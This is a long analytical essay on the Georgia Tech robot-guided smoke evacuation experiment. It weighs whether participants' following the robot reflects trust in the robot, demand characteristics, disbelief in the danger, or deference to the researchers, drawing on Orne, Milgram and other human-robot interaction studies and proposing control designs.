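These studies establish that demand characteristics can alter performance, but they measured typing speeds and test scores, which are very different from choosing an escape route. There is also evidence that people in robot experiments do not do everything that seems to be expected of them. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment by Salem and colleagues, in which the robot's odd requests included pouring orange juice into a flower pot. Participants were less willing to carry out requests that they could not undo, and none of them did anything that breached digital privacy.

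The Incorrect Guidance condition supports the same conclusion. If agreeing to follow the robot were enough to make people do so, all six participants should have gone into the dark room blocked by furniture, but only two did. Two more stayed beside the robot, as people might if they thought the task was still going on and were waiting for the next step. Demand characteristics may have kept those two in the corridor, but they did not get most of the group to enter the room.

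Being in a study of robot guides also does not always lead people to follow one. Wagner describes a virtual experiment in which a robot led remote participants to a meeting room before an emergency began. When robots then stood still and directed people onward, as the smoke robot did, only 27% followed the directions, or 19% if the robot had made a mistake earlier. When a robot travelled with them to the exit, 75% followed it, or 60% after an earlier mistake. Like the people in the smoke experiment, these participants knew they were in an experiment involving a robot. However, because they took part remotely, they may have felt less obliged to anyone than people in a building with the researchers would.

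In the on-screen experiment that preceded the smoke experiment, participants were told they could take any path, and fewer of them followed the robot than in the real building. The demand explanation predicts this result, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute it to that one instruction.

### A robot at a dormitory door

The most direct way to remove demand characteristics is to study people who do not know they are in an experiment. Booth and colleagues did this at Harvard University in March 2016. In the evenings, they stationed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, at the locked doors of two dormitories, and a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. The researchers had no contact with participants until afterwards, when they interviewed those who were willing. They left out about ten people who had already heard about the study.

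The students had reason to refuse. Signs at the doors discouraged them from letting anyone follow them in, and less than a week earlier they had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way.

Of the 108 participants, 47 were tested alone and 61 in 25 groups of two to five, for a total of 72 trials. In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out, which gave the researchers a comparison with no security risk. In others it announced that it was making a delivery and carried a box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, a food-delivery company the researchers had made up.

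| What the robot asked for | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise made a large and statistically significant difference, mainly for people who were alone. Many people who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies.

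In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. These are numbers of trials, although Wagner and colleagues report them as numbers of participants. Eight of the 15 trials involved a person alone and seven involved a group. When no one mentioned a bomb, people helped less often, in 29 of 57 trials (51%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

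The interview questions may explain why people who helped the robot mentioned a bomb more often. It seems unlikely that suspecting a bomb made them more helpful. According to the paper's description of its methods, interviewers asked people who had helped what "concerns or hesitations" they had, and asked people who had refused why they had done so. (Elsewhere the paper describes the questions as if everyone had heard both.) The question about concerns is more likely to bring up a bomb. Some people did raise the possibility while they were still with the robot, but others may not have thought of it until the interviewer asked, in which case they had not weighed the danger before opening the door.

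Even so, the study rules out the idea that people defer to robots only to please a researcher. Nobody had paid these students or told them to cooperate, and as far as they knew nobody was studying them, so most had no reason to think about what an experimenter might want.

It does less to explain why all 26 people in the main smoke comparison followed the robot. People who met the plain robot alone, as the smoke participants did, let it in only 19% of the time. The delivery robot is a closer match, because the smoke robot also carried a label that gave it a purpose, but about a quarter of the people who met the delivery robot alone still refused. These figures suggest that a robot with a plausible purpose can get many people to cooperate outside an experiment, but that something else is needed to explain why everyone followed the smoke robot.

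The acts were also very different. Holding a door open is a small favour that takes a few seconds, and any resulting harm may affect someone else. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have felt it would be rude to refuse, or may have assumed that someone else would deal with the danger. One student said she had helped only to share the video on Snapchat. None of the participants was relying on the robot to get out of a fire, and none had watched it fail at a similar job. Wagner and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that people will defer to a robot, but accept that people may do so without trusting it.

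### Ending the experiment before the test

A study can compromise between a laboratory and a dormitory door by letting participants think that the experiment has finished. *A Matter of Height* (2025) does this to test whether people comply more with a tall robot than with a short one. Participants do a computer task that the researchers present as the main part of the experiment, and then hear that the experiment is over. While they wait for their course credits, a robot comes in with a tablet and invites them to volunteer for a questionnaire of 300 questions. The researchers count how many questions each person agrees to answer.

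A version of the smoke experiment could do the same. A researcher would collect the survey, pay the participant, thank them and leave, and the alarm would sound a few minutes later. Participants would then have little reason to think that following the robot was part of the task. If nearly everyone still followed it, the instruction at the start of the session would no longer be a good explanation. Some demand would remain, because participants would still be in the researchers' building. They might also distrust the researchers, as did one of Orne's participants, who said "Psychologists always lie!", and suspect that the session had not really ended.

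Wagner's group did not take this step in their larger evacuation study, published in 2023 as *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*. The alarm went off during a human-robot experiment, so the study's very high rate of following is open to the same objection.

### Asking what participants thought the study was about

Orne believed no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, because people who know that a study has a purpose will always form some idea of what it is. He proposed finding out what participants thought the purpose was and checking whether that explained their behavior.

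The obvious way to check is to ask participants afterwards, which Orne called a post-experiment inquiry. He warned that this is easy to do badly. The experimenter hopes that the participant has not seen through the study, and the participant does not want to have spoiled it, so both are happy to agree that the participant suspected nothing. To avoid this "pact of ignorance", as Orne called it, the interviewer should begin with a very general question about the experiment's purpose, press for a guess if the participant claims not to know, and leave specific questions until much later. Ideally, the interviewer should not know how the participant behaved.

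The Georgia Tech researchers surveyed people after the smoke, and several participants attributed the danger to the experiment. But by asking about trust, the researchers supplied participants with a motive for following the robot. An inquiry like Orne's would first ask what they thought was happening when they opened the door. Later it would ask whether they believed the session was still going on, and what they thought would have happened to the study, or to their $10, if they had gone the other way.

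Even frank answers would have limited value for the main comparison, because Orne's method compares the behavior of participants who had different ideas about the study, and all 26 behaved alike. Orne also acknowledged that people may infer a study's purpose from what they did in it. Someone who says "you wanted to see if I'd follow the robot" may have reached that conclusion only after following it.

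### A quasi-control group

To get around this difficulty, Orne suggested questioning people who never go through the experiment. Researchers recruit them from the same population as the real participants, show them the equipment and explain what they would have to do. They then ask these people what the study is meant to prove and how they would have behaved. Orne first called this a pre-experimental inquiry. He later wrote of "quasi-controls", a term in the title of a 1969 chapter listed among his publications in the University of Pennsylvania's *Martin Theodore Orne*. Psychologists still ask questions of this kind, as the title of Reader (2022), *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, shows.

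Researchers could show a new group of Georgia Tech students the instructions, the robot, a video of its roundabout trip and the meeting room. They would then describe the alarm, the smoke and the robot pointing to the back exit, and ask the students what they would do and what they thought the researchers were hoping for. A second group could see the same material but be told that it showed an ordinary visit to an office building, not a study.

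If the first group expected to follow the robot and the second expected to leave by the entrance, the difference would have to come from knowing that it was a study, and the demand explanation would look strong. If both groups expected to follow, the robot would seem persuasive enough without any influence from the experiment. If both expected to leave by the entrance, it would be hard to argue that the procedure prompts people to follow, although the groups might be poor at predicting how they would behave in smoke, just as the researchers were poor at predicting how participants would behave.

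Orne used another control that relies less on imagination. In his research on hypnosis, he asked people who could not be hypnotised to pretend that they had been, and they did it well enough to deceive trained hypnotists. Researchers could likewise tell some participants that the fire was fake, without telling them how anyone else had behaved, and ask them to act as they thought someone who believed it was real would. An observer who did not know who was pretending would record where each participant went. This would also be easier to justify to an ethics board, since the pretenders would not be frightened.

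If all the pretenders followed the robot, the cues in the experiment alone could have produced the behaviour of the original 26, but this would not show that they did. Orne described these methods as approximations, not proof, because someone really trying to escape and someone playing the part may go through the same door.

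## Whether participants believed the danger was real

By the researchers' own definition, people can trust a robot only when they have something to lose. Wagner's slides have the note "Key point: risk" under that definition. In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette (2015) addressed how a robot could work out whether a situation calls for trust.

Participants may not have thought they were in much danger. Some may have thought the fire was staged, and others may have been unsure. Still others may have believed the fire was real but assumed the researchers would not let them come to real harm. Some robotics researchers call this safety assumption the "safety demand characteristic".

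### What doubt does to the risk

The formula R = Σ L × p, in which risk (R) is the sum of each possible loss (L) times its probability (p), shows how much each of these beliefs matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being misled in a real fire would be a loss of 12 for a participant, the same as hitting the floor in the trust fall.

If a participant is certain the fire is staged, they believe the robot cannot cause that loss, so R is zero however badly it guides them. To them, following the robot is as safe as staying upright in the trust fall.

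The safety assumption also brings R to zero, because the participant expects a researcher to step in before any harm occurs. This participant trusts the researchers rather than the robot.

Being unsure whether the fire is real reduces the risk of following the robot but doesn't remove it. Suppose a participant will accept a risk of up to 1.2. If they are certain the fire is real, they will follow the robot only if they think it has at most a one-in-ten chance of misleading them. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the fire is real, they will accept up to a one-in-two chance of being misled. If they think there is a one-in-ten chance, the risk cannot exceed 1.2, so they could follow a robot they were sure was wrong. An unsure participant who follows the robot may still be showing some trust in it, but much less than if they were convinced of the fire.

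Wagner wrote in his 2021 review of robot-guided evacuation that the percentage of people who follow a robot is a metric of their trust in it. The percentage measures trust only if participants think they are in danger.

### Low realism and some confusion

Wagner's slides report "low scores on realism scale" for the smoke experiment, "but noticeable change on confusion scale". They give no figures for either scale and no baseline for the change, which was presumably measured from the survey participants filled in before the alarm. In the survey afterwards, several participants also attributed the danger to the experiment.

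The realism scores are the most direct evidence that people doubted the fire, but they are hard to interpret. Asking participants how realistic the emergency was revealed that it had been staged. By the time they answered, they also knew that they had come to no harm. Someone who had been frightened for half a minute might feel foolish and give a low score. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, since a real alarm on an ordinary afternoon can feel unreal to the people who hear it.

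Hindsight would make participants seem more sceptical than they had been. Orne's "pact of ignorance" would have the opposite effect, because it gave participants a reason to hide their doubts. The scores alone cannot show which effect was larger.

Smoke can confuse even people who know exactly what it is. Roger, one of Schneier's readers, went through an evacuation exercise in similar smoke and described it as very confusing, especially in an unfamiliar place. A rise in confusion therefore doesn't rule out that participants were certain the fire was fake, though it seems to fit people who were unsure better.

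In his WUSF interview, Robinette said that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood with it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. (Wagner and colleagues' figures leave only two people who neither followed the robot nor stood by it, one fewer than Robinette's count.) The people who asked were apparently unsure whether the fire was real, since they would more likely have gone straight outside if they were convinced it was, and would have had less need to ask if they were convinced it was fake. But they did not follow the robot, and the 37 who did may have thought differently.

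Participants had reason to suspect the emergency was staged. One of Schneier's readers, who signed as "no fun", thought it too convenient that an "Emergency Guide Robot" first appeared just before an emergency. Roger noticed that a short video of the experiment showed no flashing lights, floor wardens or other people leaving the building. He added that the smoke used in such exercises is almost odourless and smells nothing like a fire. An experimenter at the front door also apparently did not come to fetch anyone, though a responsible researcher would have done so in a real fire.

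The researchers could not easily have made the emergency much more convincing without risking participants' safety. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's later group, warns that participants who panic in a sham emergency could be at risk.

### Snakes, acid and electric shocks

Psychologists had faced this problem long before the robot experiment. In the 1930s and 1950s, two researchers reported that people under hypnosis would reach for dangerous snakes and throw acid at an assistant. This seemed to show that a hypnotist could make people endanger themselves and others. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, suspected that people in an experiment would do the same things without hypnosis.

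They ran their study at the University of Sydney. Six participants were deeply hypnotised, six were pretending to be, and further groups were simply awake. The experimenter asked each person to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, but silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of it first. He then poured fuming nitric acid over a coin, let the participant watch it dissolve for about a minute, and asked them to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. Finally, he told them to throw the acid in an assistant's face, but he had secretly swapped it for a harmless coloured liquid.

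The pretenders carried out the same requests as the hypnotised participants, and so did people who were awake and not pretending. In interviews afterwards, participants invariably said they had been convinced the tasks were safe because competent, responsible scientists were running the study. They did not need to know how the scientists would protect them. Only one person reported noticing the glass, and most were surprised when their hands hit it.

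If people will reach for a venomous snake because they trust a scientist to keep them safe, they might well walk through smoke for the same reason. That trust could explain why a participant followed a robot they thought was a poor guide.

But people do not always assume that an experiment is safe. Rowland, an earlier researcher, invited 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up a rattlesnake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box. Orne and Evans pointed out that Rowland had pressed his hypnotised participants to comply, but not these people. People seem to feel safe partly because a researcher calmly insists that they go ahead. Nobody was in the smoky corridor to insist, although the robot was pointing.

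The smoke also differed from the snake because no one had announced it. Orne and Evans thought that participants expect an experimenter to warn them about any deliberate danger. The Georgia Tech participants had received no such warning, so they could have concluded either that the smoke was harmless or that a real fire had broken out by accident. Planning a study carefully does not make people safe from an accident, although participants might still have expected someone to come and help. The safety assumption is therefore most convincing for people who thought the smoke was part of the study. Fewer participants are likely to have believed in an accidental fire and still felt protected.

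Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, applied similar reasoning to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants to give another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts, supposedly to study how punishment affects memory. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. Many participants continued to the highest voltage, which Milgram took as evidence of how far people will obey an authority.

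Orne and Holland thought the experimenter's behaviour gave the deception away. He sat calmly taking notes while a man screamed to be let out of a rather trivial study of memory. A participant who took him for a reasonable scientist could infer that nobody was being hurt. Orne and Holland compared the participant to a magician's volunteer who is asked to release a guillotine blade over another volunteer's neck, and who may laugh nervously but knows that everything will be all right.

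Orne and Holland also reinterpreted Milgram's finding that obedience fell as the victim came closer. About 66% of participants obeyed fully when the victim was in another room and could only bang on the wall, compared with 40% when he was close by and 30% when they had to hold his hand. Milgram thought that participants found it harder to put a nearby victim out of their minds. Orne and Holland suggested that a good actor was more believable at close range, so people stopped when they began to think the pain was real.

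In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues examined this using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations of Milgram's experiment, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. This supports Orne and Holland, but participants reported their beliefs afterwards, and some who had given the highest shocks may have claimed doubts to excuse themselves. The smoke experiment's realism scores share this weakness.

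The guillotine example suggests that measuring fear would not settle whether participants believed the danger was real. A racing heart in the smoky corridor would show that a participant was alarmed, but the person at the magician's lever may be alarmed too, even without believing that anyone is in danger.

Researchers have done little work on the safety assumption in experiments with robots. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Safety Demand Characteristic* project lists a single publication, a 2016 study by Poston and colleagues. They gave 19 participants consent forms that described different levels of risk, and a distractor task to hide the study's purpose. They expected people who had read about greater risks to feel less safe and to see the robot differently. They reported that participants' views of some of the robot's features varied with the risk they perceived. With 19 people divided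 between versions of the form, one or two unusual participants could produce such a difference. The study also measured impressions of a robot and did not ask anyone to choose a way out of a building. It is some evidence that a consent form can affect how people see a robot, but almost none that 26 people went to a back exit because of the safety assumption.

### Doubt in real fires

The researchers can reasonably reply that the smoke experiment was at least more convincing than most studies of trust in robots. In *Framing Factors*, Cameron, Aitken and colleagues (2015) complained that the studies covered by a leading review had all taken place in laboratory-like conditions and offered little guide to behaviour elsewhere. Participants in the Georgia Tech building could see the smoke and hear the alarm, whereas people in the on-screen version sat at a computer and knew that they could not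 be burned.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real fear may explain why people followed the faulty robot in the building but not on screen. People who feel endangered might be more willing to hand responsibility for their safety to a machine. This explanation contradicts the claim that participants followed because they felt safe. But it assumes that they felt endangered, and the low realism scores cast doubt on that.

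Some of Schneier's readers doubted the result because they thought participants had probably not panicked, but calm is a poor test of whether they believed the danger was real. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019) cites research by Kuligowski showing that people rarely panic in emergencies and tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. A participant who calmly followed the robot may have been behaving much as people do in a real fire.

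People in real fires often doubt the danger too. Robinette told WUSF that people learn to ignore fire alarms because so many are false. Wagner notes in his 2021 review that some people were still at their desks hours into the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center. An experiment that included only people convinced they might die would be a poor guide to how office workers would respond to an alarm.

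Doubt about the danger does not make the participants' behaviour unrepresentative. A sample that includes sceptics is more useful to a fire safety officer who wants to know whether people will go where a robot points. The officer does not need to know whether those people trusted the robot, but the argument for overtrust depends on whether they did.

An office worker who ignores a fire alarm usually thinks it went off by mistake, whereas a participant in an experiment may think somebody set it off on purpose and is watching to see what happens. That gives the participant other things to consider besides getting out. Seeing smoke is also likely to reduce the office worker's doubts, but a participant who suspects a test might see the smoke as part of it.

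In later experiments, Wagner's group used an alarm to create the emergency. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led each participant to a cubicle and stayed in the room. Four minutes after the participant sat down, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned to the door and gestured towards it. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, which also used a smoke alarm, about 95% of people followed the robot.

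If an alarm alone is less frightening than an alarm with a smoke-filled corridor, people followed almost as often when they had less reason to be afraid. That counts against the idea that fear made people follow in 2016. It doesn't show that they followed because they felt safe, since nearly everyone followed in both studies, which left little room for a difference.

### Which exit a disbeliever would choose

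Disbelief can explain why participants did not mind following a bad guide, but it explains less well why they followed it instead of going back the way they came. If the fire is fake, the back and front exits are both safe, and the robot's advice is useless whether it is right or wrong. Someone who cares only about getting out unharmed has no reason to prefer either exit.

Wagner's slides contain some evidence for this from the group's virtual experiments. Under the heading "Subject motivation matters", he lists "No emergency = coin toss decision-making", which apparently means that people chose between exits more or less at random when there was no emergency.

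If all 26 people in the main comparison had disbelieved the danger and chosen between the two exits at random, the chance that every one of them would go with the robot would be about one in 67 million. A few disbelievers are still plausible, because four people choosing at random would all pick the robot's exit one time in 16, and five would do so one time in 32. A larger number is plausible only if they had some other reason to go with the robot. All these chances would be lower if people who aren't worried tend to go back to the door they know.

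In Milgram's experiments, disbelief alone could increase obedience. Participants who saw through the deception lost their main reason for stopping, the victim's pain, while the experimenter still told them to continue. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, participants who thought the danger was fake lost both their reason to avoid a bad guide and their reason to escape.

The on-screen experiment also suggests that knowing a fire is fake does not in itself make people follow a robot. All the participants knew they were in no physical danger, yet only 24% of those the robot had taken on a detour followed it in the emergency.

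The readers who raised the objection seem to have noticed the gap, because they supplied another motive. One, "No fun", expected to follow the robot "to complete the scenario", and another, Neto, wanted to finish the exercise properly. Both were describing people who doubt the danger and also want to do what the study asks of them. Curiosity would also explain following the robot, because a participant who thinks the smoke is harmless would feel safe finding out where the robot is sending them. It was the most common reason people gave for choosing a bad robot again in the online mazes.

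*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a newer virtual-reality experiment that tries to deal with both parts of the problem. A robot shows people round a campus building until a gunman attacks. Before the attack, the robot reminds participants that they can go wherever they like, and later that they can use any exit they see. These reminders are meant to stop participants from assuming that the simulation requires them to follow the robot. In one condition the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off, which lets the researchers see what people do without its advice. The smoke experiment had no such group, so nobody knows how many people would have used the back exit without a robot.

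Holbrook and colleagues are also adding a suit that stimulates the wearer's nerves and muscles, so that a simulated injury causes real pain. Participants would then have something to lose even though they knew the gunman did not exist, so the experiment would partly meet the definition of trust.

The coin-toss argument applies to people who thought the fire was fake and had no other motive, but it applies less well to those who relied on the researchers to keep them safe. This second group had a reason to go wherever the researchers seemed to want them, and only the robot appeared to show where that was in the corridor.

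## Whether the robot stood in for the experimenters

People who relied on the researchers to keep them safe still had to work out where the researchers wanted them to go, and the robot seemed to be showing them. The first commenter on Schneier's post, jayson, thought the robot might have been "a proxy for the authority figure who told them to follow" it. If so, participants trusted the researchers rather than the robot, perhaps sensibly.

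### What "authority" can mean

The researchers guessed that the robot had become an "authority figure", but that phrase covers several different reasons for following it. Roger, another of Schneier's readers, objected that it is perfectly reasonable to see an emergency guide as an authority in the sense of having useful information, which he called "unrelated to social authority".

A robot has authority of its own if people obey it because of how it looks and acts. In his 2021 review, Wagner wants evacuation robots to have this kind of authority through "command presence", which means presenting oneself as someone in charge. He suggests police-style beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands, and advises against childish or overly commercial designs. The smoke robot had bright lights and pointing arms. If people followed it because of these features, they would have done so no matter who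 owned it.

People may instead follow a robot because they think it has better information than they do. A reader called Cranky Observer pointed out that phones and cars now have so many sensors that a robot might plausibly detect flames behind the door marked "Exit". Wagner made a similar point in Georgia Tech's press release, saying that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Someone who follows for this reason treats the robot much like a smoke detector and doesn't necessarily feel ordered to follow it.

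Participants who saw the robot as a stand-in for the experimenters could have followed it because they thought competent people had decided where it would point. They did not need to find the robot commanding or think it had any sensors.

A person can have more than one of these reasons. Chelloveck, another reader, compared the robot to an electronic road sign, which drivers believe over a fixed sign because somebody can update it. He also assumed that somebody had tested the robot. A driver who obeys an electronic sign relies on its information, whose accuracy depends on the highway department that supplies it.

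Participants who saw the robot as a proxy for the experimenters would have relied on them and followed it because they thought its direction was right. Participants responding to demand cues wanted to help the experimenters, so they might have followed the robot even while thinking it was wrong, because the study seemed to require it. If the researchers had announced over a loudspeaker that the study had ended and the fire was real, the second group would have had no further reason to follow the robot, but the first would have had as much reason as before. The proxy explanation also differs from the safety assumption. If participants assumed they were safe, both exits would have seemed harmless, and they would have had no reason to prefer the robot's.

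### The people behind the robot

Good circumstantial evidence suggests that participants associated the robot with the researchers, who introduced them to it and asked them to follow it. The robot also belonged to the university, to which most participants had some tie, and operated in a university building.

The label implied official approval too. In the press release, Robinette wondered whether people would leave their babies with a robot if its sign said "child-care robot". People might reasonably assume that someone had checked the robot before allowing such a sign. An emergency guide in a public building invites the same assumption. Georgia Tech's Fire Safety Office did support the research, although participants presumably did not know that.

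Exit signs normally have more official backing than a robot. But a reader called Mel asked what the psychologists might have done to the signs, and a participant who thought the researchers controlled the whole building could have wondered the same thing. That participant would have had no reason to rank the signs above the robot, which was giving the more recent instruction.

Some of the people who did not follow the robot also turned to the researchers. Three asked the experimenter at the front door what was going on, Robinette told NPR in an interview that WUSF carried. Two others stood beside the robot. Weinersmith and Weinersmith write in *If A Robot Offers You A Cookie…*, an excerpt from their popular-science book *Soonish*, that these two were waiting for different instructions and that the experimenters eventually had to fetch them. None of this is strong evidence, since people in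 a smoky building might question anyone they met.

Only one participant, in the online maze with the cash bonus, is known to have put the proxy explanation in their own words. After the robot guided them well, they chose it again and explained that they did not trust the robot but did trust the programmers. They had agreed on the multiple-choice question that they trusted the robot, so Robinette and colleagues counted them as trusting it. The survey after the smoke had the same weakness, because someone who agreed that following the robot showed trust in it could have been thinking of the people who built it.

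Of the 25 people in that version who chose a good robot again, 21 said it had performed well and one mentioned the programmers. This suggests that people rarely give the proxy explanation when they describe their reasons in their own words. However, the survey asked about the robot, which gave them little reason to mention anyone else. The survey respondents also had no contact with the researchers, while participants in the smoke experiment had met at least one.

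The emergency maze provides some evidence that the robot's appearance was not enough to make people follow it. The robot in the maze looked like an emergency guide too, but about 30% of participants turned it down before it had made any mistake. Many of them said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. In the building, where a researcher had asked people to follow a similar robot, all 26 people in the main comparison followed it. The researchers' backing could explain this difference, but so could several other differences between the on-screen maze and the building.

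Wagner's later virtual experiment also suggests that people weigh a robot's directions against other information. When a robot travelled with participants to the exit, 75% followed it, but only 45% did so if they saw a crowd running the other way. If the robot had also made a mistake earlier, fewer than 12% followed it. A crowd has no official standing, so it seems to have influenced participants because they thought the people in it might know something. Participants in the smoke experiment had no crowd to compare the robot with.

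Even if participants were really trusting the researchers, they could have trusted them too much. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told people to return to their desks. The people running the building fully backed those announcements. An evacuation robot could fail similarly if its owners had not updated its map, and Wagner warns that it might then lead people to an exit that no longer exists. He recommends testing such robots every year, like other emergency equipment. Someone who follows a robot because they trust its owners is relying on them to have tested it.

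### Telling people the robot was broken

If people trusted the robot because they trusted the researchers, the researchers should have been able to undo that trust. The Broken Robot condition comes close to testing this. According to Weinersmith and Weinersmith, the robot spun in circles and led the participant to a corner instead of the meeting room, and a researcher then came out and apologised for the broken robot. All five people in this group still followed it in the smoke a few minutes later.

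Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the proxy explanation. The participants' behaviour is easier to explain if the lit-up robot had some authority of its own, because an earlier apology would not dim its lights or make its gestures less forceful.

But participants may have thought that the researchers were endorsing the robot again after the apology. Its sign was unlit on the way in but lit when they opened the door to the smoke. As far as participants knew, the researchers had had the robot in the meantime, so they could have inferred that someone had decided it was fit to use after all.

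The researcher's apology for the robot's failure to find the meeting room implied that it might be bad at navigating, but not that its owners would let it send people into danger. Ernie Van Meter, one of Schneier's readers, made this point with an imaginary uncle Jack, an alcoholic and a compulsive liar. Van Meter would not take Jack's advice or leave his children with him, but if Jack shouted that there was a fire and they should go out the back, he would go. He thought participants similarly trusted the robot's designers, assuming they did not want to kill anyone.

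The comparison is imperfect because Jack knows where his own back door is, while a broken robot may not have the correct location of any door, even if its designers mean well. Participants needed some reason to think that the researchers had good intentions and had also got the directions right.

These replies defend the proxy explanation, but they mean that no result in this condition could have counted against it. People are supposed to follow because the researchers have endorsed the robot, and also to follow after the researchers have disowned it, because its return counts as a new endorsement. A better test would keep the endorsement withdrawn during the emergency. The experimenter could hang an "out of order" notice on the robot, say that it would stay switched off for the rest of the day, and tell participants to ignore it if it moved. If they still followed it when it lit up, it would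 be very hard to argue that they were deferring to the researchers.

Five people are also too few to show that the apology made no difference. If it had cut the rate of following to 60%, there would still have been about a 1 in 13 chance that all five followed.

More than five people may have heard that the robot was broken. Weinersmith and Weinersmith say the six people in the Incorrect Guidance condition were told this too, which would bring the total to 11. All five people in the Broken Robot group followed the robot when it pointed to the back exit, but only two of the other six did when it pointed to the dark, blocked room. If the destination had made no difference, and seven of the 11 were going to follow in any case, the chance that those seven would include everyone in the Broken Robot group is one in 22. So what people could see of the route probably influenced them more than anything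 the experimenter had said.

### Obeying odd requests

Experiments in which robots make strange requests raise the same question about who participants think they are obeying. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to throw books in the trash when the robot giving the instruction was in the room than when it appeared on video. The same researchers ran both conditions, so if participants had complied only because of them, the robot's location should not have mattered. Its physical presence must have increased compliance, although the researchers' backing may still have been necessary.

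Salem and colleagues found that a robot's earlier errors did not stop people from carrying out its odd requests, which fits the proxy explanation well. Someone who thinks a researcher is responsible for a request has no particular reason to care whether the robot has made mistakes. But people who simply wanted to be helpful would have behaved the same way.

When the maze results disagreed with these two studies, Robinette and colleagues suggested that their own participants had been concentrating on escaping a simulated threat to their lives. By that reasoning, people in real smoke should have abandoned a bad robot at least as quickly. They did not, and they behaved more like the people who threw away the books. The smoke experiment, like the studies by Bainbridge and Salem but unlike the mazes, used a physical robot that researchers had brought participants in to meet.

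Geiskkovitch and colleagues have studied obedience to robots more directly, in experiments inspired by Milgram's. A robot presses people to continue a very tedious task after they have said they want to stop. Participants who give in may be responding to the robot's own authority, or they may be obeying the researchers who put it in charge.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher explain cooperation with researchers differently, as "engaged followership". They argue that the participants who continued in Milgram's experiments did so because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose he seemed to represent, not because they obeyed blindly. Haslam and Reicher point out that participants tended to resist direct orders and were more willing to go on when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment.

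If engaged followership explains the smoke experiment, participants' loyalty to the project mattered more than their opinion of the robot. Many were students at a technical university who had volunteered to help test one of its robots, so they may well have identified with the people running the study. That could explain why the robot's mistakes, and even an apology for them, made so little difference. It could also explain why most people stayed out of the dark room, since going in would have seemed pointless. Engaged followership overlaps with wanting to help the study, but it also implies that people cooperate less with researchers they do not identify with. Students from a rival university, or people who dislike robots, should therefore follow the robot less often.

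In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian varied a robot's manners while keeping the researchers' backing the same. Thirty people did Sudoku puzzles in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. A robot interrupted them to warn that the oven or some power plugs were on, or that another robot was overheating. The researchers had told all the participants that the robot was connected to the kitchen sensors and knew whether the appliances were on, but that they could choose whether to respond.

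The robot was polite to half of the participants. With the others, it came too close, approached from behind and said "Hey!" instead of "Excuse me?" People tended to respond more to the polite robot. Participants with the rude robot sometimes got up to look but didn't switch anything off. Holthaus and colleagues describe this only as a trend, because the groups were small. If it holds up, a robot's own behaviour affects whether people act on its warnings, even when researchers have vouched for its information.

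*A Matter of Height* (2025) gives some idea of how people respond to a robot's request when researchers have not asked them to comply. Before the session, a researcher told the 44 students only that robots moved freely around the lab and they might meet some. After the researcher had declared the experiment over, a robot came in and invited students to answer 300 questions, and 32 of them (73%) picked up its tablet. They could stop after every 25 questions. The students were still in the lab and the robot clearly belonged there, so they may have assumed the invitation came from the researchers.

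The shorter robot persuaded students to answer more questions than the taller one did, the opposite of what one would expect if people were responding to an imposing presence. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Saunderson and Nejat in which people were more willing to do what a robot asked when it acted as a peer than as an authority figure. These studies give little support to the idea that robots have much authority of their own, though neither involved an emergency, where people may be more willing to take orders.

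*A Matter of Height* describes work by Rae and colleagues on telepresence robots, which let someone take part in a conversation from elsewhere. The operator had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person it faced. Those participants knew they were dealing with a person through a machine, whereas participants in the smoke experiment did not know that someone was driving their robot. If they connected it with the researchers, they did so by inference.

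### Changing who introduces the robot

A direct test would use the same robot, smoke and exits, and change only who appears to be responsible for the robot. Researchers would introduce it to one group as part of their study. A building manager would introduce it to a second group as part of the fire-safety equipment, while the researchers ran an apparently unrelated study of reading comprehension. A third group would pass the robot on their way in without anyone introducing it. All three groups would find the meeting room from written directions, so none would have practice following the robot.

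The competing explanations predict different results:

| Why people follow | Introduced by researchers | Introduced by building management | Introduced by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has authority of its own | Often | Often | Often |
| They think the robot has better information | Often | Often | Often |
| They trust whoever deployed it | Often | Often | Less often |
| They want to help the study | Often | Less often | Less often |

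The building-manager group separates trust in the people behind the robot from a wish to help with the research. If people followed the manager's robot as readily as the researchers', but followed the unexplained one much less, the proxy explanation would look strong. The explanation would have to be broader, though, because participants would be deferring to whoever was responsible for the robot, not specifically to experimenters.

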